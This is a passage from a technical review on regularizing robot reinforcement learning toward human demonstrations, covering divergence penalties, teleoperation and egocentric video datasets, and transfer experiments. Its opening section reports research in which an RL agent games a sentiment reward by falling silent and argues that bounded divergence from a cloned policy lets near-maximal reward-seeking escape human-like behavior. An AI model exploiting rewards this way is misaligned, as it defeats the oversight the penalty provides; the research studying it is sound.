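In the mug example, the prior was an exact record of how often people hurried. A real developer has only a policy that predicts what people do, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this makes the penalty much less reliable.

Suppose a person would never carry hot coffee over someone's head, but the cloned policy gives this a 1% probability because the recordings don't rule it out. The clone still predicts the person very well, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. If RL then produces a policy that always takes the route over the head, its divergence from the clone is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which a large enough reward could outweigh. The new policy's divergence from the person is infinite, so no reward could outweigh that. The penalty can therefore keep the new policy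 close to an accurate clone without keeping it close to the person.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator. It considers every computable way the demonstrators might behave, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule on everything it has seen. The theorem applies when something unprecedented happens, such as the first time the mug has a lid. It states that some policy then earns nearly the maximum expected reward while its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its operation, stays below a bound. Apart from a constant factor that depends on units, the bound is

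$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward, $E$ is the new event, and $d$ is a small constant. The last term depends on the product of a target reward $v$ and the probability $\xi$ that the imitator assigned to the history so far. Since $v$ can be any value below the maximum, we can choose one that makes this product simple, though this may lower the reward.

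The proof starts from any program that predicts the demonstrators well. A slightly longer program predicts the same behavior until a lid appears, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Both programs fit recordings made without a lid equally well, so the imitator has to keep assigning some probability to the second one. If the extra code took 20 bits (far too few in practice, but easy to calculate with), the second program would keep at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An RL policy could then follow the second program with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it operated.

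The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the policy runs. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that they become scarcer extremely slowly. The theorem does not show that RL will find such a policy. The danger also depends on a separate assumption that nearly maximal reward means bad behavior, which is plausible if the reward measures only speed and success but would be wrong if it captured everything people care about.

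They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral as the imitator. The RL agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a fixed divergence budget for each 256-token conversation (tokens are word fragments). A constant penalty per token had either failed to restrain the agent or kept it from learning anything.

When allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored as neutral and gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which the imitator also assigned high probability to continued silence. Agents allowed 10 nats stayed silent only some of the time, but a separate model that compared pairs of transcripts still rated the original model's teaching better than theirs in 85% of cases.

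Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like the student's with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. Similarly, a robot carrying a mug on a longer trip could take more hurried steps with the same one-time increase in divergence. The experiment confirms that a small divergence budget can allow a lasting change in manner, but it used a chatbot rather than a robot, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

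The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives 90% to going left around the laptop and 10% to going right, while another gives 20% and 80%. The imitator then gives 20% to left and 10% to right. With the remaining 70% probability, the robot stops and asks a person what to do.

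If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy that stays close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person, and it still cannot do anything the person would never do. The robot has to ask for help often at first, though the theory guarantees that requests become rare. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even a trustworthy approximation, for a realistic system, so the paper does not test one.

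Even a perfect version would not change the result in the mug example, because the demonstrators really did hurry 5% of the time, and the penalty would still allow RL to make hurrying the norm.

### When the copy is too sure of itself

A cloned policy can also fail in the opposite way, by being overconfident in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied policies that predict an average action and a spread around it. The spread should widen where there are no demonstrations, but in their neural networks it shrank almost to zero there, because the networks were trained only to fit the recorded states.

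For such policies, the divergence includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the new policy's average action, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the clone's average and spread. If the averages differ by 0.1 and the clone's spread is 0.1, this term is 0.5. If the spread is 0.01, it is 50. A robot with a mug tipped further than in any recording would then face a huge penalty for departing from what is only a guess. The penalty can also make training unstable. When Rudner and colleagues held the clone's average actions fixed and reduced only its spread, the penalties and updates exploded and performance stalled or collapsed.

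Neither setting a minimum spread nor combining several networks solved the problem. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In one test, every version had the same average actions and differed only in how it estimated the spread. A simulated hand learned to open a door almost every time with the Gaussian process, but at most 20% of the time with the alternatives. The main drawback was that computation took about four times as long per round of training with 15,000 data points.

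This remedy makes learning work by weakening the penalty where nobody has demonstrated anything, which is where Cohen and colleagues worry that it is already too weak. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* makes the same trade-off by deliberately widening the cloned policy where demonstrations are scarce, which improved later RL in simulation and on a real arm. Suppose ten demonstrators chose between two routes and all went around the laptop. Ordinary cloning gives the straight route a probability of zero. The paper's posterior estimate, which allows for the small sample, gives it 1/12, although the method blends in only part of this estimate. If developers used the full estimate as the reference for a KL penalty, the penalty for always going straight would be 2.5 nats instead of infinite.

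The wider policy is better for finishing tasks, because the demonstrators may have missed a good route, but it may be worse for preserving the demonstrators' care. We can't tell from the data alone which applies, since ten detours could reflect a rule about laptops or just a small sample.

### What demonstrations do guarantee

There are favorable results too. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes the standard recipe of cloning an expert and then running RL with a KL penalty toward the clone. It proves that the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

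$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_{RL} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert} \,\|\, \text{clone})$$

Here $\varepsilon_E$ is the expert's own shortfall, $\varepsilon_{RL}$ is the error left over from imperfect training, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, written $\beta$ above. The guarantee holds because behaving exactly like the expert is an option available to RL, and it has a small penalty if the clone is good. The policy RL produces must therefore score about as well or better.

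The last term shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. That permits a stronger penalty, which reduces the practice needed, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the number of practice episodes the guarantee requires. This substantially benefits robots, because their practice is slow and can break things. The proof covers settings with a limited number of states or a known linear structure, so it applies only loosely to a policy that works from camera images.

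The guarantee concerns reward and is strongest when the expert's reward is nearly optimal. In the mug example, the demonstrators average only about 0.138 out of a possible 0.221, and the always-hasty policy fully satisfies the guarantee. If the reward penalized roughness enough, the same demonstrators would be nearly optimal, and the theorem would support their way of carrying the mug.

Developers can learn that reward from people's preferences between pairs of episodes instead of writing it by hand. The paper proves similar rates in this case, provided there are enough demonstrations and comparisons. The learned reward favors careful handling if raters consistently prefer the careful episode, but not if they see only whether the mug arrived.

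### Predictions for experiments

First, the theory predicts that care will erode during RL if it takes time and earns no reward. The loss should be greater when haste saves more time, when the penalty is weaker, and when more of the demonstrators hurried. This can happen even if the reward does not directly favor roughness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the change in a trait's average level at each training step equals the trait's covariance with how much training raises or lowers the probability of each output. Estimates based on this formula closely tracked changes in how much a small language model deferred to users' wrong hints, even though it was rewarded only for correct answers.

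Experimenters could therefore predict before training starts whether the cloned robot will become gentler, by checking whether its gentle episodes earn more reward than its rough ones. If gentle episodes are slower but equally successful, gentleness should decline. It should increase if the robot often drops the mug when handling it roughly, even with a reward that counts only success.

Careful behavior should persist, or even become more common than it was among the demonstrators, but only in the aspects that the reward measures. A penalty for spills should keep the mug upright, but it should keep the mug away from the laptop only if the route past the laptop also causes spills. A fair test would start from one cloned policy and run the same RL with and without the extra penalty. It would compare whole episodes, because the average divergence per step can stay tiny while the robot's manner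 changes completely.

The human prior should also be least reliable in situations unlike the demonstrations, such as a new kind of mug or a person sitting where nobody sat in the demonstrations. If the clone spreads its probability widely in such a situation, the reward should mostly determine what the robot does. If the clone is overconfident, the penalty should keep the robot close to the clone's predicted action, even though no demonstration supports it.

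## What teleoperation logs and human videos record

A policy can copy a demonstrator's care only if the recordings contain it. People carry a glass full of liquid differently from a dry one, and in good conditions a computer can tell the two apart from the movement alone. Robot training datasets come from less favorable conditions. Operators perform set tasks, sometimes after being told not to hesitate, and developers edit the recordings before training.

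### Care that a camera can detect

In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021), Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to move four glasses back and forth between shelves and a scale. Two glasses weighed 167 grams and two weighed 667 grams. At each weight, one glass was full to the brim with water and the other held only coins and screws. Like the mug of dry sand, the dry glasses separate the effect of spill risk from the effect of weight.

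A motion-capture system tracked markers on each volunteer's hand, and a humanoid robot filmed the scene with one low-resolution camera. The researchers kept only the apparent motion of the pixels from the video, so their neural network never received a picture of the glass or its contents. Its inputs were features such as the speed of the movement and the curvature of the path. They trained it on 14 volunteers, tested it on the fifteenth, and repeated this with each volunteer left out in turn.

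The network told glasses of water from dry ones with about 92% accuracy using motion capture and 91% using the camera. Guessing would have given 50%. The network told heavy glasses from light ones with only 62% and 54% accuracy, respectively, so the risk of a spill evidently changed the movement much more than an extra half kilogram did.

The figures for care exclude one volunteer who carried even the dry glasses carefully, taking a median of 2.04 seconds compared with 1.47 for the others. The motion-capture version did hardly better than guessing on this person's movements. A demonstrator like this would be a good model for a robot to copy, but the recordings would contain little information about when care is needed.

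*From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test, in which 11 new volunteers moved objects and the robot classified each movement from speed alone, as soon as it ended. On the same kind of shelves, accuracy fell to 65%, and the robot recognized only 38% of the careful movements. On a table with obstacles that forced people to take longer paths, accuracy was 81%, and it recognized 75% of the careful movements.

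On a clear table, where the glasses traveled only about 40 centimeters, it recognized just 2.5% of them. Movements with full and dry glasses did not differ significantly there in duration or in the timing of peak speed. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may not have been especially careful over such short distances, or that their care may have appeared in something other than speed, such as where they looked. Either would be a problem for robot datasets, which contain many short movements across tables.

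### How people hand things over

People follow several considerate habits when they hand someone an object, though they rarely put them into words. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun et al., 2020) reviews the research on these habits. Someone passing a screwdriver naturally holds the metal shaft so that the other person can take the handle. People adapt their grasp most when the receiver needs to use the object in a particular way, such as cutting paper with scissors, and less when the receiver will only put it down. The giver and receiver usually meet about midway. A heavier object changes how long the exchange takes but apparently not where it happens.

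The release depends on touch as well as sight. The giver holds the object more tightly than necessary, then loosens their grip as the receiver takes the weight, keeping grip force roughly proportional to the load they still carry. They also let go faster if the receiver's hand approached faster. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude that the giver is responsible for the object's safety, while the receiver controls the timing.

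The arm's movement has a typical shape too. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (Rasch, Wachsmuth and König, 2018) analyzed video of 150 handovers by 26 people and another 42 by seven people. The shoulder started slowly and gradually slowed at the end. In about half of the handovers, the giver first drew the object toward their body and then extended the elbow toward the receiver. The study rescaled all movements to the same duration before fitting its model. A robot can therefore use the model to reproduce the shape of a human handover at any speed, but the model contains no information about how fast people moved.

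A policy could learn from video to hand someone a screwdriver handle first, since the grasp is usually visible. Video is much less useful for learning how firmly to hold a cup until the other person has taken it.

### What the large datasets contain

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a teleoperation dataset that 50 people collected at 13 institutions, all using the same model of robot arm. It compares this dataset with Open X-Embodiment, which pools many earlier datasets. Some of those came partly or wholly from scripted robots, so probably not all the movements in the pool are human. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a dataset collected with 100 robots in a building fitted out to represent homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduced ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation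 dataset at the time of its release.

Human video is now available in similar quantities. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) used all of EgoDex, which pairs egocentric video with the positions of the head, upper body and fingers. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) combined recordings from university laboratories and two industry partners.

| Dataset | Recordings | Size | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
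| DROID | Teleoperation | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | 564 scenes in 52 buildings |
| Open X-Embodiment | Pooled robot datasets | 1.4 million episodes | 311 scenes |
| AgiBot World | Teleoperation | Over 1 million episodes | A purpose-built 4,000 m² facility |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperation | 130,000 episodes, 3,500 hours | 195 tasks |
| EgoDex | Egocentric video | About 830 hours | 194 tabletop tasks |
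| EgoVerse | Egocentric video | 80,000 episodes, 1,362 hours | 1,965 tasks in 240 scenes |

Older egocentric collections such as Ego4D recorded a wider range of everyday life. Punamiya and colleagues point out that they often lack precise hand positions and include activities that are too unstructured, or too difficult for current robots, to serve as demonstrations. The newer datasets therefore concentrate on tasks that robots could plausibly do. That suits teaching skills but probably reduces the variety of situations that call for care. Someone recording a listed task is less likely to be interrupted than someone filmed during an ordinary evening, who might have to cook around a child.

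Instructions also affect how much care demonstrators show. In the industry part of EgoVerse, which makes up about 95% of the hours, demonstrators were told to be "decisive", follow a consistent strategy, and avoid unnecessary hesitation and corrections, so that their movements would be clear and easy to learn from. But slowing down for a full cup may look like hesitation, so demonstrators told to be decisive may do it less.

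The university part uses a workspace of about 40 by 60 centimeters, so its movements are about as short as those in which Lastrico and colleagues could detect almost no care. One of its six tasks, placing a cup on a saucer, is a natural place to look for gentleness, but the movement may be too short to show much.

The activities are mostly solitary. Punamiya and colleagues list the 20 most common verbs in each of six categories, including cooking, cleaning and logistics. "Pick" and "place" are near the top of most lists, but "carry", "give" and "wait" are not in any of them. These actions may still occur under other names, such as "transfer", or rank below the top 20.

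Bystanders are probably scarce in the robot data too. DROID's collection protocol treats "teleoperator in camera view" as a common mistake to prevent. Keeping the operator out of view stops the policy from relying on the operator's body as a cue, but it also removes the person most likely to be near the robot. Other people could still have walked through a scene. EgoVerse's standard labels cover hands, objects, tasks and scenes, but not whether anyone else was nearby. Some recordings have extra context tags, but a developer who wanted examples of people working around one another would probably still have to search the video itself.

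### What each kind of recording loses

Video does not measure contact force. It may show a paper cup bending in a hand's grip, but a firm grip and a gentle one on a ceramic mug look almost the same.

Teleoperation could fill this gap, but often doesn't. DROID records three stereo camera views and the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and gripper, but its list of recorded features includes neither force nor touch. Once the gripper's jaws have closed on a rigid mug, squeezing harder barely changes their position, so the log contains little information about grip force. Some companies record more. For example, *Cortex 2.0* (2026), which describes a system for warehouse robots, includes gripper force in its teleoperation data.

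The operator also usually cannot feel what the robot touches. DROID's operators moved the arm with handheld virtual-reality controllers, which do not reproduce the weight of a mug or the slight tug when someone takes it. An operator handing over a mug would have to judge by eye when to let go, and the policy would learn from a release made without the feedback people normally use.

Teleoperation can also change a person's natural pace. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, found that their operators' hands moved much faster than their control software allowed the robot to move, and that vertical movements repeatedly hit the limit. In those moments, the robot's recorded speed reflects a software setting rather than the operator's choice. Egocentric video preserves pace much better, though any instructions to be decisive can still affect it.

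Lastrico and colleagues suggest that gaze might show that a person is being careful when speed doesn't. EgoVerse's university laboratories used glasses with two eye-tracking cameras, but the main visual input for training comes from the forward-facing camera. The policy can therefore learn from the direction of the wearer's head, but not directly from where in the image the wearer was looking.

None of these channels records the demonstrator's reasons, and neither do language labels. In DROID, crowd workers wrote up to three instructions for each episode after it was recorded, so the text describes what they thought the operator was doing. A label such as "put the mug on the table" would fit both a wide detour around a laptop and a narrow one.

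### Removing failures and pauses

DROID's operators marked each attempt as successful or not. The release includes 76,000 successful attempts and about 16,000 unsuccessful ones, but later users often drop the unsuccessful ones. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a version of DROID that keeps only successful episodes, and only stretches of continuous movement that last at least one second. This removes long pauses and any brief, tentative movements between them.

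This trimming removes about 20 of DROID's 350 hours. The filtered version has about 17.8 million frames, or about 330 hours at DROID's rate of 15 frames per second, so most slow movement probably survives. The trimming mostly removes moments when the operator stopped, which would include stopping to let someone reach across the table.

Filtering demonstrations by success can keep careless episodes and discard careful ones, because the filter measures only whether the task was finished. It keeps an episode in which the operator brushes past a laptop and delivers the mug, but discards one in which the operator stops because someone has leaned into the robot's path, and then gives up. These examples don't show how often demonstrations violate safety requirements.

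Editing can also make movements more careful when that helps the robot succeed. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in the MetaFine Open Competition, a contest in simulated fine manipulation. The team trained only on successful demonstrations, some generated by scripted expert procedures, and shortened or replanned those with unnecessary pauses or repeated approaches. They also made some movements gentler or more thorough, so that the gripper lifted a bottle gradually as it closed and fully seated each letter in its slot before letting go.

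In a block-sorting task, Zheng and colleagues changed the demonstrations to keep the gripper clear of neighboring blocks and added examples of recovering from an empty grasp. In crowded scenes, successes rose from 313 out of 348 to all 348. Because they made several changes at once, the extra clearance may not explain the whole improvement. The competition's score guided their revisions, so they had reason to add clearance where collisions caused failures and to remove pauses that didn't improve the score, probably including any that would have reassured a bystander.

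Some recent datasets deliberately keep what others discard:

- *Ropedia W0* (2026) includes about an hour of teleoperation with every attempt intact, to test whether a model can predict failures as well as successes.
- *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) collected 4,545 failures and only 657 successes, to train models that explain what went wrong. To train a robot policy, however, it used only successful demonstrations.
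- The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT collected AgiBot World 2026 in real homes and commercial spaces instead of a purpose-built facility. AGIBOT kept and labeled recoveries from errors, and a later part of the release, according to AGIBOT, combines human demonstrations with the robots' own attempts and people's corrections.

Careful experts make few mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. Recorded recoveries help fill this gap, but they are most useful if the labels identify the mistake, because a policy trained on unlabeled failures may learn to repeat them.

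### Skilled and unskilled operators

Researchers have studied the effect of operators' skill more thoroughly than that of their caution. The standard early study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), introduced a benchmark called robomimic. The researchers sorted six operators by experience into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs, and each operator steered simulated robots through 50 demonstrations of each task.

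The table shows success rates for putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. "Plain" means behavior cloning from only the current observation, and "memory" means behavior cloning that also uses recent observations.

| Training data | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair (100 demonstrations) | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Okay pair (100) | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
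| Worse pair (100) | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Better and worse pairs (200) | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Plain cloning performed much worse when trained on unskilled demonstrations than on skilled ones. Policies with memory nearly closed this gap on the easier task but not on the harder one. Adding data from the worse pair of demonstrators to the better pair's data lowered the success of plain cloning on both tasks, but raised the success of policies with memory.

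These numbers measure only whether the robot finished the task within a time limit. The benchmark had no penalty for rough handling, so the "better" operators were not necessarily gentler. Mandlekar and colleagues also found that the lower-quality demonstrations, which came from less experienced operators, took longer. In Lastrico's study, however, movements were slower when the glass was full of water. A developer who used speed as a proxy for quality could therefore remove careful demonstrations along with clumsy ones.

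The time limit could also matter, because a policy that copies slow operators may fail only because it runs out of time. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) trained policies on different mixtures of data from robomimic's operator groups and evaluated them under different time limits.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey try to correct for unskilled teachers during training. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to convey the same policy and that their differences are mostly noise. Their algorithm treats any action within a chosen distance of the recorded one as something the person might have meant, then looks for a policy that fits these possibilities as consistently as it can. In tests that included data from 20 people, this produced more capable robots than existing methods.

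The assumption is reasonable for a missed shot in air hockey, one of the test tasks. It is riskier for differences in how much care people take, because those may be deliberate. If half the operators pass 5 centimeters from a laptop and the other half pass 10 centimeters from it, the algorithm may settle on the single distance that makes the data most consistent, whether or not it is the safer one.

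### When software supplies the care

The caution in a demonstration sometimes comes from a program. Song and colleagues studied tasks that operators could hardly perform with ordinary teleoperation, such as moving a plate of eight small tomatoes with two robot arms. The operators could easily explain what went wrong, for instance that the plate tilted, but couldn't prevent it.

The researchers gave an AI coding agent a description of the task and the teleoperation code, and asked it to write "guardrails", rules that adjust the operator's commands before they reach the robot. For the plate, the guardrails limited the difference in height between the two grippers. After every ten attempts, the agent reviewed the recordings and revised its rules. In one round of a task to stand a marker upright, nine of ten attempts failed because the marker toppled as the gripper opened or withdrew. The agent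 then added a slow, steady release.

Operators succeeded in 0% to 10% of attempts without guardrails and in 70% to 90% with the best version of them. Policies trained on these recordings learned to output the adjusted commands rather than the operator's original ones, so they imitated both the operator and the program that adjusted the commands.

The policies seem to have learned some cautious behavior from the guarded recordings. Without guardrails at run time, a policy trained on all the guarded recordings, including imperfect attempts, left an average of 3.5 tomatoes on the plate, compared with 0.1 for one trained on unguarded recordings. Neither policy finished the task in ten trials. Guarding was not the only difference between them, because the unguarded recordings contained hardly any successes. With the guardrails active, the policy trained on guarded recordings succeeded in seven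 of ten trials.

Guardrails are a practical way to add careful behavior to data that would otherwise lack it, but they make the data harder to interpret as a record of human habits. Here the slow release came from a program's analysis of failures, but in the final recordings it could look like an operator's gentle touch. Song and colleagues stored both the proposed and the adjusted commands, so others can separate the operator's behavior from the guardrail's changes, which would not be possible from the robot's movements alone.

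### Whose habits are recorded

DROID's data collectors worked at research institutions in North America, Asia and Europe and contributed about seven hours each on average. The paper lists them among its authors, so the dataset mostly reflects how robotics researchers handle objects, though in a variety of buildings.

EgoVerse has far more people, with 2,087 demonstrators contributing about 39 minutes each on average. But one industry partner supplied 76% of the hours, so that company's recruitment, training and quality checks could affect most of the data. The composition tables break the hours down by contributor and type of task, but not by country, age, occupation or pay. Pay could matter because operators who earn a fixed amount per successful episode have a reason to hurry that hourly workers don't.

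Punamiya and colleagues report that demonstrators who watched the same tutorial videos still differed consistently in timing, coordination and hand paths. They treat this variation as a natural part of human data. A policy trained on all of this data could learn a mixture of the demonstrators' habits, weighted by how many hours each person contributed.

Some of the data in *Cortex 2.0* comes from head-mounted cameras that people wore during their normal work. These recordings should be more natural than staged demonstrations, but the workers' pace may reflect delivery targets and company rules as well as their own judgment. A robot that copied that pace in someone's kitchen might move too fast.

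The research on carefulness also draws on a narrow group of people. The 15 volunteers in Lastrico and colleagues' first study were right-handed members of the researchers' own organization, with an average age of about 29. People everywhere probably slow down when moving a full glass, but social conventions are less likely to generalize. In some countries it is polite to offer an object with both hands, and a dataset from elsewhere might contain no examples of this.

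DROID includes an identifier for each collector and the name of each building, so researchers could test whether movement speed or the room left around objects varies by person or place. Differences between countries would be harder to establish because, with only 13 institutions, a national custom would be difficult to distinguish from the habits of a single laboratory.

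## What human video adds to a robot policy in controlled tests

Each method of converting human video into training data keeps only some parts of a person's behavior. Experiments that train the same policy with and without human video show how useful those parts are.

### From hand movements to robot actions

The most direct method treats the person's hands as if they were the robot's. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20,854 hours of egocentric video. Software first works out how the head-mounted camera moved, so that a turn of the head doesn't count as a movement of the hand. It then locates 21 points on each hand. The policy learns to predict how the wrist moves and turns from its starting position in each short sequence. For the fingers, the software searches for the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the person's.

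Simple grippers need a cruder conversion. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define the position and orientation of an imaginary gripper. It didn't estimate how far the gripper was open, because this is hard to judge from video while a hand is holding something. The policy learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, so the videos didn't directly teach it how tightly to hold a cup.

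The conversion can also change a person's pace. People move faster than teleoperated robots, so *EGOWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matched one second of human movement to 1.5 seconds of robot movement. A robot that copied a person would move at two-thirds of the person's speed. It could still slow down for a full cup, because slower human movements would remain slower after conversion. In its main experiments, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) spread a fixed number of target positions evenly over each clip, which can erase even this difference. If two people carry a cup along the same path, one in four seconds and the other in eight, and both speed up and slow down at the same points, their clips produce the same targets.

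### Learning without copying the whole hand

Some methods skip hand estimation and represent the person's movements with short codes called "latent actions". One network produces a code from two video frames, and another reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code has to contain information about what changed. The policy then learns to predict these codes, and a smaller amount of robot data is used to map the codes to real robot commands.

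Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EXE*, object that such codes also pick up irrelevant details such as lighting and background. They derive their codes from estimated hand poses instead. They encode wrist position with a vocabulary of 64 codes shared by people and robots, and wrist rotation and finger angles with a separate vocabulary. When training on human video, the model learns to predict only the shared codes. This is sensible for a robot with different fingers, but a mug's tilt depends on wrist rotation, so the shared codes don't record how level the person kept it.

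In simulated two-armed tasks, EXE succeeded 76.2% of the time, while its baseline scored 66.8% in one comparison and 73.2% in another. The baseline was trained without the human video, but it also lacked a stage of training on robot data, so it is unclear how much the video contributed.

Other researchers extract only the moment of contact. *RoboPCA* (Xiao, Wang and Chen, 2026) finds one frame just before a hand touches an object and another at the moment of contact. It reconstructs the hand in three dimensions and picks the two fingers that seem to apply most of the force. It then calculates the gripper's orientation from the line between those fingers and the direction the palm faces. To find the contact point, it tracks the touched part of the object back to the earlier frame.

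A model trained on 10,000 such images averaged 83% success on nine tasks with a real robot arm, compared with 67% for the best rival method. The test compared ways of choosing a grasp, not training with and without video. Xiao and colleagues also prescribed the robot's path after contact and used a separate rule to avoid collisions, so neither the path nor the clearance was learned from people.

A policy can also learn from video that has no action labels, by predicting what the scene will look like a moment later. Li and colleagues call such policies "world action models" and compared three things for them to predict:

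- **Pixels.** The model predicts the future image itself, including irrelevant details such as the appearance of the hand.
- **Image features.** The model predicts a numerical summary of the future image from a pretrained vision network called DINO, which captures what objects are present better than their exact appearance.
- **3D motion.** The model predicts how far points in the scene will move, after a correction for head movement.

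The prediction component is removed after training, so it can help only by improving the internal representation from which the policy chooses its actions. The 3D motion target includes the speed at which a cup moved, but nothing requires the robot to carry a cup at that speed.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) shows that the choice of clips matters when training a policy on human video. In simulation, a policy trained with added, unfiltered Ego4D clips of everyday life did worse than one trained on robot data alone. Keeping only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the footage, eventually made it better. With another video collection, success under changed conditions rose steadily as the amount of video grew from zero to 1,500 hours, while success under familiar conditions hardly changed.

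### Small amounts of video in new situations

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer* provides some of the clearest evidence that a robot can learn something it has seen only people do. The researchers recorded 14 hours of human video for four tasks. For each task, the robot data covered a related skill, but only the human video showed the new element. For example, robots had packed eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by color. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, either on the robot data alone or on an equal mixture of robot data and human video.

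| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Putting away spices in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, and the others show the share of objects the robot put in the right place. Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials, so the larger gains are more certain than the one for clearing a table.

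Human video did not help when the model had no robot pretraining, or pretraining with only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, it didn't help even with half the variety. Demonstrations of the new tasks collected on the robot itself were about as useful as human video for the eggs and the dresser, but clearly better for clearing the table.

In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test at the data company Scale. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five hours of robot demonstrations, either alone or together with five hours of human video of the same tasks. The table shows how often the robot completed the whole task.

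| Task and setting | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Objects into a container, new scenes | 20% | 40% |
| Cup onto a saucer, new scenes | 30% | 45% |
| Objects into a container, familiar scenes | 70% | 60% |
| Cup onto a saucer, familiar scenes | 65% | 55% |

The video made the robot better in unfamiliar scenes and somewhat worse in familiar ones. Doriwala and colleagues don't report how many trials these percentages are based on, so the ten-point losses could be partly chance. But the losses are plausible, because human movements differ from the robot's and may have made the policy less precise.

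### What more video improves

Zheng and colleagues tested much larger amounts of human video, pretraining models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and then fine-tuning each on the same robot demonstrations. The five tasks required finger dexterity and included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000 hours, where it was still rising.

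The robot also learned new tasks from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones per task. It folded a shirt in 88% of trials and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. The model needed both large-scale pretraining and a stage of training on about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data, recorded on similar tasks from matching viewpoints. Models that skipped either stage failed.

In EgoStudy, Yuan and colleagues separated the effect of human video from that of robot data more carefully. They kept the robot data and the amount of training on it fixed, and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. In simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate of a VLA rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and that of a world action model from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials per setting, these are gains of only 13 and 14 successes, and either could easily be due to chance. But the models also became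 steadily better at predicting wrist positions in robot recordings they had not trained on, which makes a real benefit more likely.

In EgoStudy, adding more human video did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or fingertip positions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in estimating hands from video hide these smaller movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments during contact. This matters for care because a robot needs the right wrist rotation to keep a mug level and good finger control to hold it gently. Finger data is still useful. When Zheng and colleagues removed it from pretraining, their robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. But EgoStudy's results suggest that adding more video won't reliably make finger movements more precise.

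Human video can also make a robot policy worse. Li and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on 2.5 to 3 hours of its own demonstrations per task, then added either two hours of human video from the same scenes or 7 to 21 hours from more varied ones. With plain behavior cloning, the added video often made the robot worse at placing a cup on a saucer and folding a T-shirt. People tended to hold the cup from the side, but the gripper had to grasp it from the front, so the policy attempted human-like grasps that the robot could not carry out. Only the third task, bagging groceries, benefited, because people and the robot picked up those items in similar ways.

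Two further experiments support this explanation. Human video had helped the robot pick up groceries, but it hurt performance when demonstrators deliberately picked them up in ways the gripper could not copy. On the cup task, human video had hurt performance until demonstrators imitated the robot's grasp and viewpoint, which made the video helpful.

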